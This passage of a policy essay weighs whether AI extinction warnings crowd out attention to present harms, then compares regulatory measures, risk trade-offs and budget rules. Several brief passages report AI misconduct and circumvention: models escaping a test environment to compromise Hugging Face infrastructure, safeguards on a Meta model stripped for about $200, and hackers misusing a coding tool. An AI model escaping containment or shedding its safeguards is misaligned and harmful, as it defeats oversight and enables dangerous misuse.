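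The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want public pressure for rules on AI, including rules against extinction risks. They recommend talking about jobs and children to build that pressure. If they are right, concern about present harms could help people who worry about catastrophe, contrary to the mirror argument that it draws attention away from catastrophic risks.

The test is also some evidence that warnings of extinction don't take up much of the public's political energy, since they don't seem to inspire much action. But Trippenbach and colleagues note that when voters don't consider an issue important, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. A few worried officials could still change a ministry's priorities without any change in public opinion.

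### News coverage and legislation

Extinction gets a fairly small share of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles on AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count under several topics.

| Topic | Share of articles |
|---|---|
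| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| – including privacy | 13.6% |
| – including discrimination | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as overreliance | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Even a small share of coverage can matter to a single topic. Suppose every article on existential risk replaced one on discrimination. Without that displacement, discrimination would have received about 20% of coverage instead of 13%. This assumption is extreme, and if the loss were spread across all present-day harms, each would lose much less.

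Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles compared with 6.8%) and environmental risks less often (0.7% compared with 2.4%). This difference does not establish that coverage of existential risks crowds out coverage of environmental ones, since right-leaning editors may simply be less interested in the environment.

The figures are also rough. An AI model sorted the articles, and it put about 15% of the descriptions of harm into a clearly wrong category in a sample of 1,060 that people had also classified. The counts don't show which articles made the front page. The data also end in October 2024, and Alexander says the companies' warnings have become more dire recently, so the share may now be higher.

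Legislators don't seem to be preoccupied with extinction either. Hung and colleagues found that more than twice as many US federal documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals. A similar number, 84, mention AI that works less well for some groups of people. Environmental harm, which is already happening, and AI pursuing its own goals get 38 mentions each. Neglect therefore affects both present harms and possible catastrophes. MIT warns that the AI model used to produce the counts tends to find coverage where there is little. The counts also don't measure how long legislators spent on each risk, or what they would have discussed otherwise.

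### Money and researchers

Donors interested in catastrophic risk have a lot of money. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away about $34 million in 2025, of which about $29 million (86%) went to AI work.

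Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of donors, expects donations for AI safety to be much higher in 2026 than in 2025, and Coefficient Giving to more than double its own. It cautions that the numbers are often best guesses.

Work on present-day harms has large donors too. *AI Ethics Grants* (Almeida, 2026), a post on a grant-search company's blog, counts half a billion dollars from ten foundations for AI ethics, fairness and governance. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million to a fund that supports work against discrimination and biometric surveillance, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The figures cover different periods and sometimes overlapping kinds of work, so comparing the totals would not be very useful.

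Whether funding for AI safety crowds out work on present harms depends on what donors would have funded instead. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big safety funders have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hasn't yet brought in much money from new donors. Most of the growth in safety funding therefore probably doesn't come from people who used to pay for work on bias. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest cause after AI safety in 2025 was biosecurity, with about 7% of its funding, so less money for AI safety might well have meant more for preventing pandemics. This is fairly good evidence against crowding out among private donors, but it is little evidence about governments, which have to pay for both kinds of work from the same budget.

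Donors concerned about advanced AI also complain of neglect. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) calls efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI "profoundly underfunded", although Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit other donors at the time. Both sides could be short of money, because they compete less with each other than with spending on more capable AI. Brauner and Chan want companies to shift some of that spending towards safety and research on social impacts.

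Roytburg and Miller found similar amounts of AI safety and AI ethics research in the 6,442 conference papers they studied. Of these, 2,874 used only safety vocabulary, 2,959 used only ethics vocabulary, and 609 used both. Safety research hasn't replaced ethics research at these conferences, though the balance depends partly on which conferences the researchers chose.

The two groups are also less closely connected than chance would predict. A chain of at most five co-authorships links 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. They stress that the connections between the fields depend on few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration has little to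 do with the split between safety and ethics.

The research communities working on catastrophic risks and present harms can be separate without drawing people or attention from each other. An established researcher is unlikely to change fields because of an open letter about catastrophe. New students are more likely to be influenced, but co-authorship data can't show what they would otherwise have studied.

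### From attention to protection

If warnings of catastrophe harmed people now, people should have lost some protection against present-day harm because of them, but a clear case is hard to find. Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, issued the same year as the extinction statement, also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Narayanan cites the order as an early example of the safety and ethics coalitions benefiting from each other, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. In 2025 California adopted both its law on catastrophic risk and its rules on automated hiring tools.

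The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a real case of concern about catastrophe displacing present harms, because its drafters removed discrimination from one list of risks but kept loss of control. But they did so because of a legal definition, and removing loss of control too wouldn't have brought discrimination back. Britain's AI institute shifted its focus from bias to security and crime, which include present harms such as fraud. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as whether a developer should spend its effort on removing biased data. They are right that the general claim of distraction lacks support, but much of their evidence consists of a few prominent laws, which can't rule out that present harms lose attention inside a regulator's office.

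There is even less evidence for the reverse argument, that concern about present harms draws attention from catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* claims that disputes over AI ethics have made the Trump administration so hostile to the word "safety" that it is hard to get officials to consider existential risk. The post offers no data for this, and the administration's AI Action Plan called for testing advanced models for biological and cyber risks.

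## Measures that help with both kinds of risk, and measures that conflict

A legislature doesn't have to choose between reducing present-day harm and reducing catastrophic risk if one law does both. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) pointed out that people worried about current AI and those worried about far more advanced AI have no reason to argue when they would recommend the same action. Baum suggested three such actions: persuading more AI researchers to care about how their work affects society, researching how to make any AI system more beneficial, and making policy that covers all AI.

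### The complementarity argument

Three law professors later made a stronger claim. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that present and future risks each strengthen the case for regulating AI as a technology, in addition to regulating particular uses. The longer article behind it, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), gives the full reasoning:

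1. Serious errors can enter an AI system at any stage, from its design to changes that people make after its release.
2. Nobody may be able to fix some of these errors afterwards, so regulators need to oversee every stage.
3. This oversight would catch discriminatory systems as well as dangerous ones.
4. Rules adopted for present harms give lawmakers a statute to amend when new dangers appear. Fear of catastrophe, in turn, wins those rules support from people who care little about discrimination.

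Their examples cover the whole life of a system. At the design stage, Amazon built a hiring model on records of past hiring, and the model downgraded women. During training at OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so a model learned to write what human raters liked least, which was sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Before deployment, a company might have to show that its system was safe, accurate and non-discriminatory to get a licence. After release, researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model, which then answered questions it had previously refused about a pandemic flu virus.

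These cases are good evidence that every stage needs attention, but weaker evidence that the same check would catch both kinds of problem. An inspector looking for bias in Amazon's data would have examined old hiring decisions, while OpenAI needed an alarm that could stop a training run at night.

Red teaming, one of the professors' main examples, has the same limitation. A red team can look for toxic answers and dangerous biological advice in the same week, but it would probably miss a two-point gap in interview recommendations, which Gao and colleagues needed thousands of paired CVs to measure. What bias tests and weapons tests share is mostly their prerequisites, such as a legal right to examine the model, secure access to it and people who can design experiments. That overlap is still useful, because a regulator that has obtained access for one test doesn't have to obtain it again for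 the other.

### Which measures reduce both kinds of risk

A measure should count as helping with both kinds of risk only if it has a working mechanism for each. Incident reporting, outside audits and whistleblower protection can meet this standard if lawmakers write the rules broadly enough, but documentation and liability don't meet it on their own.

| Measure | How it can reduce discrimination | How it can reduce catastrophic risk |
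|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reports from several employers point to one faulty tool | Near misses warn other developers before a disaster |
| Outside audits | Auditors submit paired applications and compare selection rates | Auditors test for dangerous abilities before release |
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can reveal a bias test that managers ignored | An engineer can reveal a danger before release |
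| Documentation | Software companies learn what the developer tested, and applicants get evidence | Officials can check the safeguards, but only if release waits for them |
| Liability | Compensation makes bias expensive | Weak, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe |

Incident reporting needs to cover near misses to be of much use against catastrophes. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. A scheme that covered only deaths would have missed this incident. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office, so other developers could check their own test environments before something worse happened.

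Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus gives the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Office will receive those providers' reports of serious incidents. If a model developer sold its own recruitment tool, the Office could learn of a biased ranking of applicants and an escaped model through the same channel. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly suggests that the channels used for outside risk assessments could also be used to share information about harmful events.

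Whether an audit helps with both kinds of risk depends on what the auditor has to look for. Many developers would prefer an audit against their own safety framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that these frameworks typically cover two to four areas, drawn from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. An auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its framework could approve a badly biased model. OpenAI and Meta state criteria for including a risk, among them that the harm be severe, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable. Hiring discrimination would probably fail the last two, though neither company explains why the risks it left out don't qualify. Because this type of audit doesn't cover discrimination, it doesn't belong among the measures that help with both kinds of risk.

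Whistleblowers matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a test went badly. The California report notes that legal protection tends to apply only if the employee reports on an approved topic and follows the prescribed procedure. The choice of topics can leave out either kind of risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover bias. The state's general whistleblower law covers reports of illegal discrimination, but it may not cover reports of a dangerous release, because the release may be legal. Employees in California therefore need both laws. In the EU, one set of protections covers reports of any breach of the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk duties have been postponed, and a vendor of hiring tools can't breach them until they apply.

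Documentation is clearly useful against discrimination. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for a general-purpose model, because fairness depends on the context, but that lawmakers can specify the process each party should follow. In hiring, for example, a model's developer could disclose which groups it had tested for, and the company building recruitment software on the model could test the rest with its own job descriptions. If neither did so, a rejected applicant could show a court that the records were missing. After a mass-casualty attack, the same records would mostly help investigators. They could help prevent an attack only if somebody with the power to delay the model's release read them first, and under the EU Code the AI Office might not see a developer's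 assessment until release day.

Arbel and colleagues see liability as both an early warning and an incentive to test carefully. Liability can be slow as a warning, as the Workday case shows. The incentive works well for harms a company can pay for, but less well for larger ones. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $100 million. A company that cared only about money would spend no more than that to remove the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that reveal a danger too large to compensate, which would partly restore the incentive. Mandatory insurance might do so too, if any insurer would offer enough cover. Arbel and colleagues say that lawsuits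 aren't enough without oversight beforehand.

### What experts expect to work

A 2024 survey tested whether experts also see an overlap. Its organisers invited 303 specialists, and 76 of them rated 27 measures for the largest general-purpose models. For each measure, they said how far they agreed that it would reduce four kinds of risk:

- disruption of critical sectors, such as power or digital networks
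- damage to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and other serious threats to public health and safety
- harmful bias and discrimination

Three measures stood out: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60% of respondents agreed that each would help with each of the four risks. This supports the complementarity argument fairly directly, because most respondents thought the same three measures would help with both bias and weapons.

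Respondents also chose a combination of ten of the 27 measures, and more than 40% included each of the three leading measures. That threshold is only slightly above the 37% expected from random choice, so the agreement ratings are better evidence.

The respondents were 29 specialists in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons of mass destruction and eight in critical infrastructure. These groups are too small for fine comparisons between fields, because a single answer would change the result by seven percentage points among bias specialists and by more than twelve among infrastructure specialists. People from industry made up 17% of those invited but 8% of those who replied, so the results are least informative about what companies would find practical.

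The survey also asked people to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a sensible way to compare ideas, but these conditions are the most likely to fail in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that public reports on outside audits vary greatly in form and substance, and that developers' own reports often mention outside evaluators without explaining their methods. By some analyses, the quality of reporting has declined.

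Later studies provide only indirect evidence. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classified the recommendations in 13 documents. Testing and auditing appeared in 12 of them and accounted for 127 recommendations, or 15% of the total, while whistleblower protection was among the least common. As the paper notes, these counts show popularity, and a rarely mentioned measure could still be effective. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about mitigation only as a general package, so their results don't show how effective audits or any other individual measure would be. The case for the three leading measures therefore rests on plausible mechanisms and expert opinion, not on trials that compare outcomes.

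### When reducing one risk raises another

Some measures against one category of AI risk can get in the way of addressing others, although Tokson and colleagues see little reason to think so. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener called such conflicts risk–risk trade-offs, in which a measure aimed at a "target risk" creates or increases a "countervailing risk". They sorted these trade-offs by whether the two risks are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people. The table applies their four types to AI.

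| | Mostly the same people | Mostly different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of risk** | Risk offset: secrecy stops attackers from learning about a hazard but lets a dangerous mistake go unnoticed | Risk transfer: restricting a model that finds software flaws protects vetted firms but leaves others exposed |
| **Different kind of risk** | Risk substitution: bias testing protects applicants from discrimination but exposes their sensitive data | Risk transformation: monitoring protects possible victims of an attack but intrudes on innocent users |

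What is fair depends partly on who bears the new risk. People who face both risks can at least say which they would prefer. If the new risk falls on someone else, a reduction in total risk isn't enough to make the measure fair, and those people have a reasonable claim to safeguards or compensation. Graham and Wiener also hoped for "risk-superior" measures, which reduce the target risk without raising another. The first question about each conflict is therefore whether a different design could avoid it.

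### Sensitive data for bias tests

A company can't compare how a tool treats disabled and non-disabled applicants unless it knows, or can estimate, who is disabled. But EU data-protection law restricts the use of information about health, ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and some other matters. The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited exception for detecting and correcting bias. According to Orrick, the Digital Omnibus, now in force, extends the legal basis for bias testing to AI models and systems more widely.

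This change gives a developer whose model is used in many hiring tools firmer legal ground to test the model for bias. Under the new rule, the developer may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary and must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. It must also replace names with codes, control access, limit sharing and delete the data promptly.

The Omnibus removes a legal obstacle to testing for bias but does not require companies to test. Some companies may still prefer not to, because a company that never tests has no embarrassing results that an applicant's lawyer could demand.

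The privacy risk falls largely on the people the test is meant to protect, and small groups bear most of it. Suppose 30% of applicants get interviews and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point disadvantage for disabled applicants, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need data on roughly 4,300 disabled people. If 5% of applicants are disabled, the company would have to collect health information from about 87,000 applicants. If this data leaked, it could harm some of them more than the bias would.

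Synthetic CVs are the best place to start. Gao and colleagues used them to test fourteen models without using any real applicant's ethnicity. But synthetic CVs can miss patterns in real careers, such as the gaps in work history that the Workday plaintiffs say can reveal illness. When a company needs real data, an independent body could hold the sensitive information, match it to the tool's decisions and return only the totals. The company would learn how much outcomes differ between groups without learning who is disabled. Applicants would still have to trust that body, and very small groups would need extra protection because a total for three people reveals a lot about each.

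### Monitoring users for dangerous misuse

Developers scan conversations for dangerous use. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had noticed suspicious activity two months earlier and traced it to hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state. They had used its coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Without monitoring, it might have learned of the attacks only from the victims, if at all.

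When a service screens conversations for planned attacks, most of the people who lose privacy are innocent. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning a serious attack. An automatic filter flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Staff would then have to read the conversations of 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones, including many novelists, virologists and security researchers.

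A second automatic check, before staff read anything, could greatly reduce the intrusion. If it kept 90% of the dangerous cases and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, staff would read about 1,081 people's conversations, and one in 13 of them would be a real threat. It would also miss nine planners. In practice the second check would do less well, since both systems may wrongly flag a thriller about a poisoning for the same reason.

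Storing conversations causes a separate problem, because others can demand them for purposes the company did not intend. In May 2025 a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users, who were not parties to the case, had deleted themselves. A developer can reduce this risk by storing only what its filters flag, setting early deletion dates, and letting an outsider check how often staff open a conversation and why.

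Developers can also check customers' identities before giving them access to the riskiest features, which was one of the 27 measures in the 2024 survey. Identity checks let a biology laboratory work without constant suspicion, but the developer then knows who asked each question. They suit a few powerful features much better than an entire chatbot, where people may ask about an illness or an abusive partner because they are anonymous.

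### Restricting or releasing the most capable models

Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users makes it harder for attackers to get help, but it also lets one company decide who receives a powerful tool. A small hospital outside the scheme may have to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its software, which is the risk transfer in the table. Restriction can concentrate power more generally, because firms with the best models gain an advantage over competitors, customers and governments. Experts in the Delphi study thought power centralisation almost as likely to cause a catastrophe as weapons and cyberattacks, so anyone who cites that study to justify restricting models should also worry about concentrated power.

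Publishing a model's weights spreads that power. It also helps with present-day harms, because outside researchers can test a fixed copy for bias as often as they like, and the developer can't withdraw their access. But publication can't be undone, and the possible victims of misuse have no say in the decision. Built-in refusals also offer little protection once the weights are public. The Meta model cost an estimated $5 million to train, and removing its safeguards cost about $200. Arbel and colleagues concede that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, so the experiment is better evidence that safeguards are weak than that an attack is likely.

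The EU AI Act exempts developers of openly released models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Arbel and colleagues likewise favour caution about sharing large models but would allow smaller, vetted ones for experiments and safety research. However, their licensing proposal could worsen concentration, because a rich company can afford a long approval process more easily than a university can.

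The 2024 survey included staged release, in which a developer starts with few users, widens access as monitoring increases its confidence, and only then publishes the weights. This seems the best available compromise if the developer also tests a version with the safeguards removed, because months of safe use on the company's own servers are weak evidence of what a criminal could do with a copy that never refuses. For models that remain too dangerous to publish, an independent body could set the criteria for access and hear appeals. The capability would stay restricted, but the developer could no longer grant access to whomever it favoured.

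### Secrecy about hazards

A detailed report on how a model helped testers with a biological weapon could also help an attacker. But if the developer withholds the details, outside scientists can't spot mistakes in its tests, and a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous model. This is the clearest risk offset of the four because both risks are catastrophic and both fall on the general public. Withholding the details reduces the danger only if they would have helped attackers more than they would have helped outside scientists.

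Arbel and colleagues recommend a mixture of "transparency and opacity". They want openness where it supports safety research, reveals investment in dangerous abilities or holds officials to account for being too lax. They would restrict information on training techniques, model architecture, certain test results and even some outputs, and they warn courts to be extremely careful about including it in public filings. They suggest that a judge should sometimes examine it in private.

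This advice could make discrimination harder to prove. A rejected applicant may need to know how a model was trained and tested, which is the kind of information Arbel and colleagues want to protect. A judge reviewing the evidence alone is also a poor substitute for an opposing expert who knows what to look for. A protective order is usually better, because it lets the applicant's expert examine the evidence but not publish it.

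California's frontier AI law has a similar compromise for public reports. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The weakness is that the same rules apply to redactions for commercial reasons as to those for public safety. A developer could hide an unflattering result by calling it a trade secret, and readers would have little chance of challenging that claim.

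A better rule would have the developer publish its conclusion, the name of the outside evaluator and whether that evaluator agreed, and would restrict the dangerous details to the regulator and a few cleared scientists. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that evaluators such as METR sometimes publish their own accounts of their work, which gives readers a version that the developer didn't write alone. Bias results need much less protection, because a table of interview rates by sex and ethnicity doesn't help anyone build a weapon. A company that wants to withhold such a table should have to give a different reason.

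## How to divide limited money and staff between risks

An inspectorate that can test models for both bias and dangerous abilities must decide how much time to spend on each. It could focus on the risks with the largest expected harm, or on those where its work would reduce harm the most. It could guarantee a minimum for protecting people's rights and optimise how it uses the remaining time, or it could give priority to preventing irreversible catastrophe. All four rules have reasonable premises, but they can lead to opposite budgets.

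### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. A regulator has $10 million a year. Discrimination causes 100 units of harm a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cause 50,000 units. The $10 million could either remove 40% of the discrimination or reduce the chance of catastrophe by 2%, from 1% to 0.98%.

| | Discrimination | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
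| Expected harm each year | 100 units | 500 units |
| Share that $10 million removes | 40% | 2% |
| Expected harm removed | 40 units | 10 units |

The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Where the money goes | Expected harm removed |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected harm first | Catastrophe | 10 units |
| Most harm removed per dollar | Discrimination | 40 units |
| Minimum for rights, then optimise | Discrimination | 40 units |
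| Irreversible catastrophe first | Catastrophe | 10 units |

The example assumes a common unit for measuring both harms, which is hard to find. It also treats staff as if they could be moved between risks as easily as money, although an expert on employment law can't quickly switch to testing for biological weapons.

### The largest risk or the most effective measure

Spending the most where expected harm is largest can misdirect money, because the size of a risk doesn't show how much anyone can do about it. In the example, a regulator who spent this way would give up 30 units of protection every year. Saeri and colleagues report the view that power centralisation is "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Even if a risk like that is enormous, the next million dollars may provide more protection when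 spent on another risk.

The size of a risk is a better guide to where research is worth paying for. Suppose $1 million of research had a 10% chance of finding a measure that removed 20% of the catastrophe risk for $10 million. If it succeeded, the regulator could remove 100 units a year instead of 40. A 10% chance of those 60 extra units is worth an average of 6 units a year for as long as the risk lasts. Spending the same $1 million on discrimination would give a one-time reduction of about 4 units.

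The second rule is to spend each dollar where it removes the most expected harm:

harm removed = probability × severity × share of the risk that the measure removes

The measure against discrimination prevents 40 units of expected harm, compared with 10 for the measure against catastrophe. The result would reverse if the measure against catastrophe removed more than 8% of the risk (8% of 500 is 40), or if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 4% (4% × 50,000 × 2% is 40). These are fairly modest changes in quantities that nobody can measure well.

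This rule doesn't always give everything to one risk, because the easiest improvements usually come first. If a second $10 million would remove only 8 more units of harm from discrimination but 10 from the catastrophe, the regulator should spend it on preventing the catastrophe.

The main difficulty is estimating what a measure achieves. The regulator can check the 40% by running paired CVs through hiring tools before and after the measure takes effect, but it has no such check for the 2%. Officials who fund only what they can measure will tend to favour the measure against discrimination, even when the other is better. Expert estimates like those in the Delphi study could supply the probabilities of harm, but not the effect of each measure.

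*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a partial solution for cyberattacks. It models an attack step by step, with and without help from a language model, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers and attempts. Defenders can then look for bottlenecks. If AI makes it easy to write convincing emails but attackers still struggle to move through a hospital's network, the hospital should spend its money on keeping the network hard to move through. Each step still needs an estimate, but an estimate for one step is easier to test than an estimate for a whole catastrophe.

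### A guaranteed minimum for rights

Spending where money removes the most harm can leave some people with no protection. Suppose the measure against catastrophe improved enough to remove 10% of the risk, or 50 units. The regulator would move its whole budget there, and rejected applicants would get no protection. People who think equal treatment is a right, rather than one benefit among others, would object even though total harm had fallen.

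A guaranteed minimum prevents this. If the regulator reserved 30% of its budget for discrimination and benefits were proportional to spending, the reserved money would remove 12 units and the rest would remove 35. The total would be 47 units instead of 50, which seems a small loss. But if the measure against catastrophe removed 40% of the risk, the same guarantee would reduce the total by 48 units a year and be much harder to defend to the possible victims.

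Some evidence suggests that people like such compromises. *‘We simply do not know’*, an article by Cass Sunstein, cites research by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which people chose principles for distributing goods and services. Most wanted to maximise average well-being as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. This only indirectly supports a minimum budget for rights, since the participants weren't dividing money between preventing discrimination and preventing catastrophe.

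The hardest objection is that the victims of a catastrophe have rights too, including the right to life. A defender could answer that the state already owes legal protection to particular applicants who are losing out on jobs now, and can't excuse its failure by pointing to a better use of the money. That is a good reason for some minimum, but it doesn't determine the amount. It would probably be better to guarantee a service than a fixed share of the budget, which might be too little one year and wasteful the next. For example, a regulator could promise to examine every credible complaint within six months and spend whatever that takes.

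### Putting irreversible catastrophe first

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argued that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Another is that politicians may delay without good reason when they would have to pay now for distant benefits. The principle also depends on a distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't.

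Under uncertainty, a regulator might follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which you either get $100 or get shot if you choose A, and get either $50 or a slap on the wrist if you choose B. If you knew nothing about the probabilities, B would be the sensible choice. Following John Rawls, Gardiner recommends maximin when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. He adds that the threat has to be realistic.

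In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that policymakers have long regulated risks they could only estimate, such as pandemics.

Applied strictly to the invented budget, however, maximin favours spending the money on reducing discrimination. Neither option prevents the worst case, since even the measure against catastrophe leaves a 0.98% chance of one. In a year with a catastrophe, total harm would be 50,100 units if the regulator had paid for that measure and 50,060 if it had spent the money on discrimination. A regulator who wants to put catastrophe first needs a different rule, such as reducing its probability as far as the budget allows. Maximin is more useful for decisions that can rule an outcome out, such as whether to build a dangerous system at all.

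In a later article, Sunstein suggests breakeven analysis for cases in which people know a range of outcomes but not the probabilities within it. The same method can be used with a range of probabilities. If the yearly chance of the invented catastrophe were between 5% and 10%, the measure against it would remove between 50 and 100 units, which is more than the 40 units available from reducing discrimination. If the range were 0.1% to 10%, the measure would remove between 1 and 100 units, and the analysis wouldn't show which option was better.

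Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The mildest is that the rule is trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost almost nothing. Some economists object that the rule requires infinite aversion to risk, but he replies that this criticism assumes known probabilities. Others deny that true uncertainty exists, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they have in mind. He answers that a person can bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn without knowing how many balls are blue. He finds the fourth objection strongest: complete uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

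Cost is also a problem for maximin. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many very bad hazards with probabilities from 1% to 90%. If it spent heavily on preventing even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for a hazard that was 90% likely. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule doesn't cost a great deal. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

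*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to ranking AI safety projects only by how much they help to prevent future catastrophes. Work on present harms would automatically get low priority, and experts on those harms would have no part in political deliberation about safety. Supporters of the ranking could accept these effects in order to prevent something worse. They would find it harder to dismiss the paper's other argument, that people with broader expertise in how technology and society interact could contribute ideas that also help to prevent catastrophes. The paper calls this plausible but doesn't estimate the size of the benefit.

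### Very small probabilities of vast harm

The philosopher Huw Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is good advice for aircraft and power stations, but without a lower limit on probability, people could win any budget argument by describing a larger disaster. If someone claims that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a trillion units of harm, its expected benefit is 1,000 units, which would apparently justify ending all the regulator's work on discrimination to fund it. If a critic reduces the probability to one in a trillion, the advocate can raise the harm to a quadrillion units and get the same result.

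Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic would exclude such claims, though somebody has to decide what counts as realistic. A numerical threshold is also easy to get around, because an official can split a 1% risk into 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a probability of only 0.001%. The threshold should therefore apply to the total risk.

It also helps to check the evidence for a project's estimated chance of preventing a disaster. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance without a great deal of data, and when the chances are that small, it may be just as easy to imagine the project causing the disaster as preventing it. A regulator could reasonably cap what it spends on projects justified by such small chances, or spend nothing on them.

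Catastrophic risk from AI can be estimated from larger numbers than these. Tokson suggests separately estimating the chances that people develop AI far beyond human abilities, that it acts against human interests, and that it then causes extinction. Each part has some precedent, such as existing systems that pursued the wrong goal, or species that died out after humans arrived. With invented chances of 50%, 20% and 10%, the risk of extinction is 1%. Doubling each figure raises the risk to 8%, and halving each lowers it to about 0.1%. The 4% at which the regulator's decision changes is within this range.

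That is too imprecise for a close decision. But anyone who thinks the risk is one in a billion would have to defend an extremely low figure for at least one of the three parts.

### How much future harm should count

Governments usually give future harm less weight than present harm, a practice called discounting:

present value = future harm ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a discount rate of 3% a year, harm in 5 years counts at about 0.86 of its full value, and harm in 50 years at about 0.23. If the invented catastrophe could happen only in 50 years, the 10 units the regulator could remove would count as 2.3, and the measure would have to remove about 35% of the risk to compete with reducing discrimination. Discounting makes much less difference over shorter periods. Harm in 2050, the expert panel's median date for very capable AI, would count at about half.

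One reason to discount future harms is economic growth. If people in 2076 are richer, losing $100 will hurt them less. Another reason is uncertainty, since an unrelated disaster might make today's project worthless before it does any good. A third is pure time preference, which means giving a harm less weight simply because it comes later.

In February 2026, the UK's official discount rate for short-term proposals was 3.5% after inflation, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*. The formula has separate terms for growth (2%), the risk of catastrophe (1%) and pure time preference (0.5%). The rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, according to HM Treasury's background to a review of discounting.

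Many people object to pure time preference because it conflicts with equal regard for future people. A child born in 2070 will suffer as much from an illness as a child born today. But removing pure time preference would only lower the discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. At a constant rate, harm in 50 years would then count for 23% as much as the same harm today, instead of 18%. Most of the discounting comes from growth and uncertainty, which someone with equal regard for future people could accept.

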